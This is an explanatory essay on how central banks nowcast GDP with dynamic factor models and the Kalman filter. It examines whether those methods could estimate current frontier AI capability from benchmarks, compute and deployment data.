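# Nowcasting frontier AI capabilities from benchmarks, compute and deployment data

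## What nowcasting is and what it would need in order to work for AI

Central banks set interest rates to suit the current economy, but the broadest measure of that economy, gross domestic product (GDP), is published quarterly and after a delay. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate about four weeks after a quarter ends. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) puts the wait at six weeks in Japan and eight in Canada. A policymaker in Washington in mid-May therefore has an official figure for January to March but none for April to June. In the meantime, partial data come out on employment, factory output, retail sales, trade and business confidence. Nowcasting uses these data to produce a running estimate of current GDP growth.

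Measuring how capable the best AI systems are today presents a similar difficulty. Test results, estimates of computing power and figures on use come in piecemeal, and no statistical office combines them. The central banks' methods may be able to, if the data meet those methods' requirements.

### Nowcasts, forecasts and official figures

The word "nowcasting" comes from meteorology and combines "now" and "forecasting". Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small brought it into economics in 2008, with a model first used at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington in a project that started in 2003. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past. The definition includes the recent past because measurements can arrive late. In mid-April, for example, the first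 quarter is over but its GDP is still unknown. More generally, a nowcast is an estimate of the current value of something whose official or full measurement comes later, or never.

A nowcast differs from a forecast mainly in its short horizon. Giannone called it "a very short-term forecast" in *Hey, Economist! How Do You Forecast the Present?* (2017), a New York Fed interview with three economists who built the bank's model. A forecaster predicting GDP two years ahead has no data from the period in question, but a nowcaster already has some and gets more every week. This data matters for accuracy. In the literature that Bańbura and colleagues reviewed, forecasters and statistical models beat a naive guess of constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, above all for the current quarter.

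A nowcasting model weights each figure by how closely its series tracks GDP and how early it arrives. A simple average of indicators gives every series the same weight and has no good way to handle a missing latest figure. In a nowcasting model, a business survey with a loose link to output can carry a lot of weight in the first weeks of a quarter, when no production data exist, and much less once they do. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues illustrate this with the spring of 2020, running models for seven advanced economies on the data available each week. By mid-April the models estimated a second-quarter contraction close to double digits, although statistical agencies had published almost no hard data on the lockdowns. Unlike older central bank methods, which pooled several small regressions, the models also forecast every incoming release, so an economist can say which surprise moved the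 estimate and by how much.

A nowcast is a model's estimate of an official statistic, not the statistic itself. BEA calculates GDP from source data that the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and others collect, and revises the figure as fuller data come in. *GDPNow* (2026), the Atlanta Fed's public nowcast of GDP, carries a notice that it is not an official forecast of the Atlanta Fed.

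For the third quarter of 2026, for example, GDPNow's final estimate was annualised growth of 3.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026). BEA's first figure, at the end of October, was 3.4%. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3%, a revision of 0.9 percentage points (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). The revision increased the nowcast's error from 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. BEA's third estimate is due on 23 December. By 1 December, the Atlanta Fed was already nowcasting fourth-quarter growth, at 3.1%.

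### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York introduced its Staff Nowcast model on 12 April 2016 and promised weekly reports from that Friday. The announcement, *Just Released* (2016), said that economists cannot observe current conditions as easily as someone can check the weather by looking out of the window. In April, for example, the bank did not yet know how fast the economy had grown between January and March. The model's estimate for those months was 1.1%. When a reader asked in the comments why the Atlanta Fed's nowcast for the same quarter was 0.1%, the bank answered that the two models were different and that its policy was not to comment on the gap. Staff briefed the bank's president on the nowcast before policy meetings, alongside a forecast based on their own judgment.

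In September 2021 the bank stopped publishing the Staff Nowcast. It blamed uncertainty around the pandemic "and the consequent volatility in the data", according to the Reuters columnist McGeever. Publication resumed on 8 September 2023 with a redesigned model that was less sensitive to extreme figures, and with probability bands around each estimate. The suspension matters for any attempt to use the method elsewhere, because the bank had some of the best economic data in the world and a model with five years of public use, and it still judged the output unfit to publish when the economy stopped behaving as it had before.

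### The same problem in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings learned from data, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards successful outputs, such as a correct answer or code that runs, which makes them more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

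Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time. It can include only models the public can use, or also those that companies keep in-house, and anyone estimating the frontier has to specify which.

Evidence about frontier AI arrives at different times. A developer will often publish benchmark scores on the day it releases a model. Independent test results come later, and so do the estimates of training compute that outsiders piece together when the company discloses nothing. Revenue and user numbers tend to appear when a company has a reason to announce them. The evidence also comes in different units, such as percentages of tasks, counts of operations and numbers of customers. The companies that sell the models produce much of this evidence. They have a commercial interest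 in how it looks, and they choose which tests to report.

The coverage is also patchy. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a post from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a single scale built on nearly 40 benchmarks. In discussing it, Epoch AI acknowledges that compute data are much thinner for closed models, especially recent ones, and that test results are spottier for small models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares capability with the prices of AI services, infers one capability number per model because no benchmark covered every model in its sample and some benchmarks went out of use before the sample ended. Even a complete set of scores would be hard to interpret. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a model that scores zero on a programming test may still be able to program a little, and one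 that scores 100% has not necessarily mastered programming.

These projects do part of what a nowcast would do. Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks, and *The Price of Intelligence* adds prices for comparison but leaves them out of the capability estimate. Neither combines test scores with compute, revenue and use into one running estimate of the frontier.

### Five conditions

Nowcasting might carry over to AI because its equations apply to any set of series, and economists already use them for inflation and trade as well as GDP. But the method works for those quantities because their data have certain properties, which AI data may lack. Argia Sbordone, another of the New York Fed economists in the 2017 interview, said that nowcasting is particularly relevant for slow-moving variables whose figures arrive with a substantial lag. Figures on AI capability certainly arrive with a lag, but it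 is less clear that capability itself changes slowly.

Nowcasting seems to depend mostly on five conditions. If AI data met them, a nowcast of AI capability would deserve trust for the same reasons as a nowcast of GDP. If the data don't meet one of them, whoever builds the nowcast needs a substitute for that condition or has to make a weaker claim.

1. The target has a definition, and later evidence can check the estimate. GDP roughly qualifies because BEA measures it by a documented method and publishes the result on a known date. The check is less firm than it looks, since the average revision between BEA's first and latest figures was 1.1 percentage points when the New York Fed economists gave their interview. They also said that they aimed at the underlying level of activity more than at any one GDP release. Andrea Tambalotti gave this answer to a question about the first quarter of 2017,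 for which the model had estimated 2.7% and BEA first reported 0.7%, later 1.2%. It is a fair answer, but a dangerous one for a quantity that nobody ever measures, because it could excuse any miss. The official series keeps economists honest here. For AI, someone would have to say what the number stands for and what later observation could show it to be wrong.

2. The indicators share a few common causes. If employment, output and sales all follow one underlying state of the economy, each is a partial reading of that state, and the model can use the series it has to stand in for those it lacks. GDP data qualify well: Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues report that most successful applications assume a single common factor. Economists mostly feed such models growth rates or changes, so the shared movement is more than a shared upward trend. AI data make that harder to establish. Newer models do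 better than older ones on most tests, and two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if they measure unrelated skills. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) addresses this by first removing from each benchmark the part that a model's release date predicts, and then looking for a common factor in what remains. How much of the apparent general factor disappears in that step indicates how much of it the calendar already contained.

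3. Each indicator keeps a stable relation to the target. For GDP this holds in ordinary times. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, reconstructed what the redesigned model would have estimated in each quarter since 2006. Against BEA's first figures, the mean squared error of the final estimates was 1.3 before the pandemic and 7.7 in the ten quarters from the end of 2020, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.1 points before and 2.8 after. Those ten quarters leave out the two wildest ones of 2020. In AI there are reasons to expect drift even without a crisis. Developers can tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark, a weakness that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes its own scale inherits. The same work estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A statistical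 model can follow a steady drift if it has enough data to estimate the rate, whereas a sudden break will look at first like a change in capability.

4. Anyone using the data understands their delays and gaps. The Atlanta Fed posts a calendar for GDPNow that lists the day and hour of each release for the whole of 2026. Retail sales are missing from the dataset on a given morning because the Census Bureau has not reached its publication date, and the reason has nothing to do with whether sales were good. Standard nowcasting methods rely on this: they fill the gap from the other series and draw no conclusion from the gap itself. Even the exceptions in GDP data are mostly harmless in this sense. After the government shutdown of 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter and set the first figure for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter's end, but everyone knew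 why. When an AI company leaves a benchmark out of an announcement, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it ran out of time or disliked the result. In the second case the silence is evidence too, and a method that ignores it will come out too optimistic.

5. A record of past errors exists, so that people can test the uncertainty bands. GDPNow has one that runs from 2011. Over 56 quarters its final estimates missed BEA's first figures by 0.77 percentage points on average, and the Atlanta Fed itself concludes that this gives no compelling evidence of an advantage over professional forecasters. Such a record is also how one learns that a band is too narrow. In a reconstruction of the third quarter of 2020, the New York Fed model ended with an estimate of 24.9% and a band only 2.7 points wide that should have held the true figure with 68% probability; BEA's first figure was 33.1%. The test is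 worth something only if it uses the data as they stood at the time, and that can be hard to arrange. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues give the example of Google Trends, an index of search activity whose past values change as engineers adjust the algorithms behind it. GDP gives forecasters four fresh tests a year. An AI nowcast would need its own run of estimates, published before anyone knew the answer, and some agreed event to play the part of BEA's release.

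## How a central bank nowcast is computed

Most central bank nowcasts use a dynamic factor model, a statistical model that explains the shared movement of many indicators, such as hiring, output and sales, with a few unobserved factors. Each time new figures come out, an algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the estimate of the factors, and with it the estimate of GDP growth.

### The dynamic factor model

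In the notation of Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, the core of the model is two equations:

yₜ = Λ Fₜ + eₜ

Fₜ = A Fₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The first equation relates the indicators to the factors. yₜ is the list of indicators in month t, rescaled to make them comparable. Fₜ is a much shorter list of factors, often only one. Λ (lambda) contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each indicator responds to each factor. eₜ is the part of the indicators that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a strike at one carmaker or sampling error in a survey.

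The second equation describes how the factors change from month to month. The matrix A contains the coefficients that relate this month's factors to last month's. With one factor and a coefficient of 0.8, a factor that was 1 unit above its average last month would be 0.8 units above it this month, before adding the shock uₜ. This shock is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Q. The equation makes sense for GDP because booms and slumps usually last a while, so data from recent months help estimate the current one.

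The leftover terms in eₜ can also persist from month to month, but the model assumes that they are unrelated to the factors and to each other, so anything two indicators have in common must come from a factor. This assumption never holds exactly. Small violations do little harm, according to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, but adding a series that nearly duplicates another makes forecasts worse.

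On 15 May 2019, weak industrial production for April lowered the second-quarter nowcast from the New York Fed's old model by 0.251 percentage points. Capacity utilisation, which the Federal Reserve calculates by dividing industrial production by an estimate of capacity, lowered it by another 0.299 points. The model had probably counted much of the same bad news twice. Almuzara and colleagues dropped capacity utilisation from the 2023 version because it moved so closely with industrial production. Using two AI benchmarks built from similar programming problems would create the same risk of double counting.

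Economists can't observe the factors or the loadings, so they estimate both from past data. A common method, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts from a rough guess, then alternates between estimating the factors from the loadings with the Kalman filter and estimating the loadings from the factors by regression, until the fit stops improving. The New York Fed's 2023 model instead uses a Bayesian method, with 35 series, including GDP, that go back to January 1985. The nowcast is the model's estimate of the missing latest value of GDP.

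### The Kalman filter

The filter is easiest to follow with one factor and one indicator. The numbers here are invented. The loading λ is 1, the factor's persistence a is 0.8, the variance q of the factor's monthly shock is 0.34, and the variance r of the noise in the indicator is 0.5. At the end of last month, the estimate of the factor was 0.5, and the variance of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty, was 0.25.

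1. Predict. The expected value of the factor this month is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The variance P of this prediction is a² × 0.25 + q = 0.16 + 0.34 = 0.50. It is larger than last month's because a new shock may have hit.
2. Compare. The predicted indicator is λ × 0.4 = 0.4. Suppose the published figure is 1.0. The difference, 0.6, is the news.
3. Weight. The filter multiplies the news by the Kalman gain, K = λP / (λ²P + r) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5.
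4. Update. The new estimate of the factor is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and its variance falls to (1 − Kλ)P = 0.25. Next month starts from these two numbers.

The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with how noisy the indicator is. If the noise variance were 4.5, the gain would be 0.1 and the same surprise would move the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.46. The gain also shrinks as other data reduce uncertainty about the factor, so business surveys have less influence later in the quarter. With many indicators and several factors, the steps are the same but use matrices instead of single numbers.

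### The ragged edge

On any day, some series run up to last month and others stop one or two months earlier. Economists call this uneven end of the dataset the ragged edge. The filter compares, weights and updates using only the indicators that have a figure. If the month's indicator in the example had not come out yet, the estimate would stay at the predicted 0.4, with a variance of 0.50. After a second month without data, it would be 0.32, with a variance of 0.66. As months without data continue, the estimate moves towards the factor's long-run average of zero, and its variance rises towards about 0.94, the variance of the factor itself.

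Older central bank methods filled each gap in the data with a forecast from a separate model and needed a different specification for each pattern of gaps. The Kalman filter handles any pattern with one set of coefficients.

GDP creates gaps of its own because it is quarterly. Modellers treat it as a monthly series with a published figure only in the third month of each quarter, and link that figure to unobserved monthly growth rates. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, write the link for the first quarter of 2025 as follows:

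growth in the quarter ≈ ⅓ November + ⅔ December + 1 January + ⅔ February + ⅓ March

The weights follow from the definition of quarterly growth, which compares the average level in January to March with the average level in October to December. Growth in January raises the level in all three months of the new quarter and none of the old one, so it counts in full. Growth in March raises the level in only one of the three months, so it counts for less.

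### From a surprise to a revision

Once a model predicts every series, each release splits into a part the model expected and a part it did not. Only the second part, the news, changes the nowcast:

revision = sum of [weight × (released figure − predicted figure)]

The weights come from the estimated model. If I is the column of surprises released together and y is GDP growth, the revision equals E[y I′] E[I I′]⁻¹ I, where E is an average under the model and the prime turns a column into a row. The first term measures how closely each surprise moves with GDP growth. The inverted term discounts surprises that overlap, so that the same information isn't counted twice, provided the model captures the overlap.

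The New York Fed used to publish the whole calculation each week. In the week to 5 April 2019, its nowcast for the first quarter rose from 1.31% to 1.40%. The table below condenses the breakdown of that change in the *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for that date.

| Source of change | Predicted | Released | Weight | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment index, survey of manufacturers | 53.3 | 57.5 | 0.013 | +0.055 |
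| Private payrolls, ADP (thousands of jobs) | 226.7 | 129.0 | 0.000207 | −0.020 |
| Official payrolls (thousands of jobs) | 61.5 | 196.0 | 0.000168 | +0.023 |
| Eleven other releases | | | | −0.038 |
| Data revisions | | | | +0.064 |
| Parameter revisions | | | | +0.004 |
| Total | | | | +0.088 |

The payroll lines need care with units. The report prints the weight on official payrolls as 0.168 with an asterisk, because the bank multiplied such weights by 1,000 to make them legible. The real weight is 0.000168 percentage points of GDP growth per thousand jobs, or 0.168 points per million jobs. The effect is therefore:

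0.000168 × (196.0 − 61.5) = 0.000168 × 134.5 = 0.0226

The report rounds this to 0.023. Anyone who missed the asterisk would get a rise of 22.6 percentage points.

Two days earlier, the payroll company ADP had estimated that private employers added 129,000 jobs. Although this was a gain, it lowered the nowcast because the model had predicted 226,700.

The same surprise in official payrolls raised the nowcast for the second quarter by 0.094 points, four times as much as for the first. By early April the model had three months of data on the first quarter and almost none on the second, so new data could tell it more about the second. March growth also carries over into the average level of April to June.

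The last two adjustments in the table are data revisions and parameter revisions. Data revisions are corrections to figures that agencies had already published. Parameter revisions are the effect of re-estimating the model's coefficients. O'Keeffe and Petrova separate these two effects from the effect of new releases by computing the nowcast in stages. They first add the new releases, keeping the old figures and coefficients. Then they substitute the corrected figures, and finally the new coefficients. The change in the nowcast at each stage is the effect of the update made at that stage.

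In the week to 5 April, the bank attributed the 0.1-point rise in its nowcast to news from that week's data releases, but all 14 releases added only 0.020 points. Corrections to old data added 0.064 points, nearly three quarters of the total.

This accounting explains why a nowcast moved but does not show that the nowcast is right. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 24 May records that the nowcast for the first quarter of 2019 ended at 1.43% after five months of itemised updates, while BEA's first estimate was 3.2%.

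### Adding up the parts of GDP

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow instead divides GDP into 13 components, forecasts each and adds them up much as BEA does. This works because GDP is by definition the sum of consumption, investment, government spending, exports and the change in inventories, minus imports.

For most components of GDP, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow uses a bridge equation, a regression of the component's quarterly growth on the growth of related monthly data. These equations can work very well. For business investment in structures other than mines and wells, Patrick Higgins, who created GDPNow, reports a correlation of 0.97 between BEA's figure and one built from monthly construction data (*Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, 2025). The Atlanta Fed also runs a dynamic factor model, but uses the factor only to fill in monthly figures that agencies have not yet published.

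Other components, such as investment in intellectual property, have no close monthly counterpart. GDPNow therefore makes a second forecast from past quarterly figures alone and averages it with the bridge equation's forecast, using weights based on past accuracy. The weight on the bridge equation generally grows as monthly data arrive, according to TABE's *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), a set of webinar slides. In October 2025, for example, the forecast contribution from inventories in the third quarter was 0.3 points based on the monthly data and 1.0 points based on the quarterly model. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the combined forecast was 0.4 points.

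Building the estimate from its parts makes large changes easy to trace. On 29 January 2026, GDPNow's estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025 fell from 5.4% to 4.2%. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) show that new data had cut the expected contribution of net exports from 1.88 percentage points to 0.65, which accounts for the whole fall.

The method is less accurate when BEA treats the data differently than the model does. In early 2025, large amounts of gold entered the United States. The monthly trade figures counted it as imports, which GDPNow subtracted, but BEA leaves such gold out of GDP. The final nowcast for that quarter had the largest error since 2020, and a version adjusted for gold had a smaller but still large error. BEA then used its judgment to raise its estimate of drug inventories because pharmaceutical imports had surged. GDPNow, which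 used unadjusted Census Bureau data, forecast that BEA's revised figure for first-quarter inventory growth would be $97 billion in 2017 dollars, but it was $160 billion.

A pure factor model has a different weakness, because it does not incorporate the definition of GDP. In March 2019, the New York Fed's model lowered its nowcast by 0.084 points when imports were weaker than predicted, even though imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. This can make sense, since weak imports often accompany weak demand, but when imports change for another reason, the model gets the sign wrong.

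O'Keeffe and Petrova's model joins the two approaches. They take GDP itself out of the factor model and nowcast six components with it, then combine these using each component's share of spending in the previous quarter:

GDP growth = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₆g₆

Here g is the nowcast growth of a component and w is its share, which is negative for imports. For inventories, the model nowcasts the contribution to growth directly. Because a single factor model produces all six nowcasts, the economists can still compute the news in every release and give a probability range for GDP and each component.

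On 18 April 2025, the standard New York model put first-quarter growth at 2.58%, while the component-based model put it at −3.16%. January imports alone had lowered the second figure by 2.01 points. BEA's first estimate, on 30 April, was −0.3%, so both models were off by about 2.9 points, in opposite directions. O'Keeffe and Petrova had pointed to a likely reason before the release. Companies were stockpiling goods ahead of tariffs, and imports that go into storage add as much to inventories as they subtract from net exports. Without the import surprises of December and January, their nowcast would have been −0.79%.

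AI capability has no counterpart to the national accounts. Nobody has a formula for adding up skill at programming, mathematics and office work, so a nowcast of AI would have to get its weights from correlations, as a pure factor model does. It could then go wrong in the same way as the New York model did with imports, because a correlation can hold for years and then fail when the indicator starts to move for a new reason.

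### Accuracy in ordinary times

The simplest benchmark is a forecast that always guesses average growth. Its typical error is the standard deviation of GDP growth, which was 2.31 percentage points in 2000–2019 on Higgins's figures. GDPNow's typical error just before BEA's first estimate is about half that. Its root-mean-squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.17 points from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, and 1.15 points in a test on earlier data from 2000 to 2013. The periods do not match exactly, but that does not explain such a wide gap between GDPNow and the benchmark.

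Professional forecasters are a harder benchmark. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and Then* (2016) reports that over 19 quarters between 2011 and 2016, GDPNow's average absolute error was 0.56 percentage points, against 0.60 for the consensus in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. The two forecasts sometimes differed widely. In five of those quarters, GDPNow predicted growth below 0.5%, while the survey consensus was at least 1.3%.

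Nowcasts generally become more accurate as more data arrive. In Almuzara and colleagues' reconstruction, the New York model's typical pre-pandemic error fell from about 1.5 percentage points two months before BEA's first estimate to 1.2 one month before, and to 1.1 in the final nowcast.

O'Keeffe and Petrova report that their combined model cuts the root-mean-squared error of the standard New York model by about 15% on average, over 75 quarters from 2006 to 2024 excluding three extreme ones. The combined model is more accurate than GDPNow until about six weeks before BEA's release and less accurate after that. The 15% probably overstates the improvement somewhat. O'Keeffe and Petrova tried more than 60 other specifications on the same quarters and chose at least one feature, the treatment of inventories, because it performed best. A model chosen this way usually does a little worse on new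 data.

The error in a single quarter can be larger than the average. GDPNow's last estimate of GDP growth for the final quarter of 2025 was 3.0%, and BEA's first figure was 1.4%. For the next quarter, the nowcast was 1.2% and BEA's figure was 2.0%.

### The pandemic and the 2023 redesign

The New York Fed's original model had fixed variances and responded to news in proportion to its size, so an employment surprise a hundred times larger than usual moved the nowcast a hundred times as far. Extreme months also distorted the model's estimated loadings and variances, since a few enormous observations can outweigh decades of ordinary ones.

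The 2023 version keeps the factor structure and makes three main changes. The first is a moving long-run growth rate. The indicator equation becomes:

yₜ = μ + ι gₜ + Λ fₜ + eₜ

Here μ holds each series' fixed average, and gₜ is a drifting trend, equal to its previous value plus a small random step. ι (iota) applies the trend only to output growth. Average US growth has declined since the early 2000s, and a model with a fixed average would keep forecasting a return to the old rate.

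The second change lets volatility vary, so the size of typical shocks, both to the factors and to individual series, follows its own random path. The model can then treat 2020 as turbulent without assuming that every period is. The third change multiplies the size of the shock by an outlier term, which normally equals 1 but can jump to between 2 and 5 for a single month.

The earlier worked example shows how these changes affect the Kalman gain. Suppose the indicator is −9.6, ten units below the predicted 0.4. With fixed variances, the gain is 0.5 and the estimate of the factor falls to −4.6. If the model treats the reading as an outlier in that one series and multiplies the standard deviation of its noise by 5, the gain drops to about 0.04 and the estimate falls to about zero. If it instead multiplies the standard deviation of the factor's own shock by 5, the gain rises to 0.95 and the estimate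 falls to about −9. Whether the model treats the reading as noise or as a collapse depends largely on whether related series show large errors at the same time, so it needs several related series that report promptly.

Almuzara and colleagues also added a factor that is active only from March to September 2020, to capture movements specific to the pandemic. Their reconstruction includes this factor from April 2020, when no one could have known that it would be necessary or when it should end.

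Even with this help, the reconstructed nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 fell from 1.4% to −2.2% on 3 April and to −16.4% two weeks later, after bad manufacturing surveys. When the April employment figures came out in early May, it dropped to −143.1%. GDP cannot shrink by more than 100%, but a linear model can still produce such an estimate. Better news and reclassified outliers then brought the nowcast back to −36.4%, fairly close to BEA's first figure of −32.9%. Almuzara and colleagues take the episode as a sign of the model's flexibility. That is fair for the final estimate, but a policymaker who looked in early May would have seen an impossible figure.

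The redesign changed accuracy little in calm periods. On pre-pandemic quarters, the new model's final nowcast had a mean squared error of 1.3, against 1.5 for the old model. One month before the release, the old model was slightly more accurate, at 1.4 against 1.5. Almuzara and colleagues give no errors for the old model after 2019, so their results do not show how much the redesign helped in the conditions that prompted it.

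The nowcasts also became less steady after the pandemic. They moved an average of 4.8 points per quarter in 2017–2019 and 26.5 in 2021–2022. Re-estimated coefficients and reclassified outliers accounted for 6.3% of the movement in the first period and 19.0% in the second.

The new model's final nowcasts had a mean squared error of 7.7 over the ten quarters from the end of 2020, compared with 6.5 for its nowcasts a month earlier, so the last month of data made the nowcast worse on average. A constant guess of 2% would have had an error of 9.0, only a little worse than the model's. The first quarter of 2022, when the nowcast was 4.1% and BEA reported −1.4%, accounts for much of the model's error. Without that quarter, the error is 5.3 for the model and 8.7 for the constant guess.

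## What exactly would be estimated

A nowcast of U.S. GDP estimates a figure that the Bureau of Economic Analysis later publishes. AI capability has no official figure, so a nowcaster has to choose a target and specify which models and prices it covers. Some targets are much easier to check afterwards than others.

### Four candidate targets

The easiest target to check is the score that the best model will get on a named benchmark. The nowcaster has to specify beforehand the version of the benchmark, who runs it, which tools the model may use, and the date by which a company must have released the model. "The best model released by 31 December will solve 60% of these problems when Epoch AI tests it" is a claim that somebody can settle in January. But few people care about the score for its own sake. If companies train their models towards the test, the nowcast can be right about the score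 and still mislead people about what the models can do. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that leading models score too near the ceiling for the test to separate them.

A latent index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) represents an unobserved general level of capability. It is closer to what people mean by capability and can outlast any single test, but no later measurement will reveal its true value. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's value can shift even when the data on that model have not changed. A nowcaster can compare early values with later ones, but this is not an independent check because the same method produces both.

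An index also hides differences between models. The table shows some values from an early version of the ECI, for models released in 2025. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and FrontierMath is a much harder set. The settings in brackets control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and setting | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
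| o3 (high) | 144.25 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 144.11 | 87% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no extended reasoning) | 138.07 | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (32K reasoning budget) | 142.50 | 78% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.00 | 87% | 25% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.63 | 91% | 27% |

o3 and GPT-5 mini have almost the same score on the index, but GPT-5 mini solved twice as many FrontierMath problems, so o3 presumably made up the difference on other benchmarks. Whether the two are equally capable depends on which capability is being estimated. One solution is to keep a separate index for each field, as Epoch AI also does. In its own example, a model scores 155 on the general index, but its mathematics results are typical of a model that scores 160. However, taking the best value in each field can produce a frontier that no single model reaches, because one company may lead in mathematics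 and another in programming.

The third candidate is a time horizon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. Testing this estimate on new tasks requires paying skilled people to do them first, which becomes more expensive as horizons lengthen. The estimate also depends on who does the tasks. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired outsiders on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, so a task that takes an insider one hour could take a newcomer ten. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon on them may not carry over to other work.

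The fourth candidate is a real-world effect, such as the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as a public measure. According to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. That figure was for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. People care about this quantity directly, but someone has to decide what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models.

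The measure could describe the frontier only if other companies adopted the same definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) splits the question into inputs, process and outputs, with measures that include use of AI agents, lines of code changed and an internal capability index. Staff surveys would not easily replace such measures. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even a perfect measure of research share would mix capability with adoption. If researchers took six months to learn to use a new model well, the share would rise over those months even though the model had not changed.

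### Which models, and at what price

The public frontier is the best model that outsiders can use. It doesn't change between releases and jumps on the day a better model comes out. In the factor equation of a nowcasting model, the shock would be zero on most days and large on a few, so the smooth monthly dynamics used for GDP would fit poorly. Between releases, the nowcaster is uncertain only about how good an existing model is.

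The internal frontier is the best model inside any laboratory. It can advance for months without outsiders seeing it, and indirect evidence about unreleased models is patchy. It is also harder to define, because a training run produces usable versions long before the company considers the model finished. A workable rule might count any model that staff use for real work on the date in question. Outsiders can check the estimate if the company later releases that model without further training. Otherwise, they need access to the version staff used.

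Access to a company's internal data helps only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with staffing, computing power and employee surveys. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so readers cannot repeat the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's access to unreleased models was restricted. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. "The frontier" can mean one company's best model or the industry's, and the two can improve at different rates.

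Price complicates all of this. In the table, letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length raises its index by 4.4 points and more than doubles its score on OTIS Mock AIME, but the extra reasoning costs money. A nowcaster can handle this by defining the frontier as a function of price:

F(p) = the highest capability available for at most p dollars per task

Suppose the best model has an index of 150 and costs $10 per task, while the best model at $1 has an index of 142. A company then releases a model with an index of 150 that costs $1. The frontier regardless of price has not moved, but the frontier at $1 has risen by 8 points. A named benchmark score or a time horizon would not change unless its definition included a budget. A real-world effect probably would, because more people could afford to use the new model.

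The right version depends on the purpose. Someone worried about what a well-funded attacker could do needs the frontier at any price, while an economist studying employment needs the frontier at prices ordinary firms will pay. Even estimates of the frontier at any price depend on the tester's budget, because testers can observe only what a model does within that budget. A tester with more money may therefore find a higher frontier in the same model.

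### Does capability have a unit?

A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 5 degrees as at 30, but nobody has established a scale like this for AI capabilities. Raising a score from 10% to 20% might take a minor improvement on one benchmark and a new training method on another.

The ECI appears to solve this. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the even spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that the method assumes between capability and scores. Suppose someone replaces every index value C with a new value:

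C′ = 2^(C/5)

They then adjust the benchmark curves to match. The new scale ranks all models in the same order and predicts the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. But if the best model's capability rises by a steady ten points a year on the original scale, it quadruples every year on the new one.

This alternative scale resembles Epoch AI's existing index, on which a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If every minute of horizon is an equal unit of capability, this upgrade added more capability than all previous AI progress. By the same rough conversion, it would be a gain of about 6.5 points on the index.

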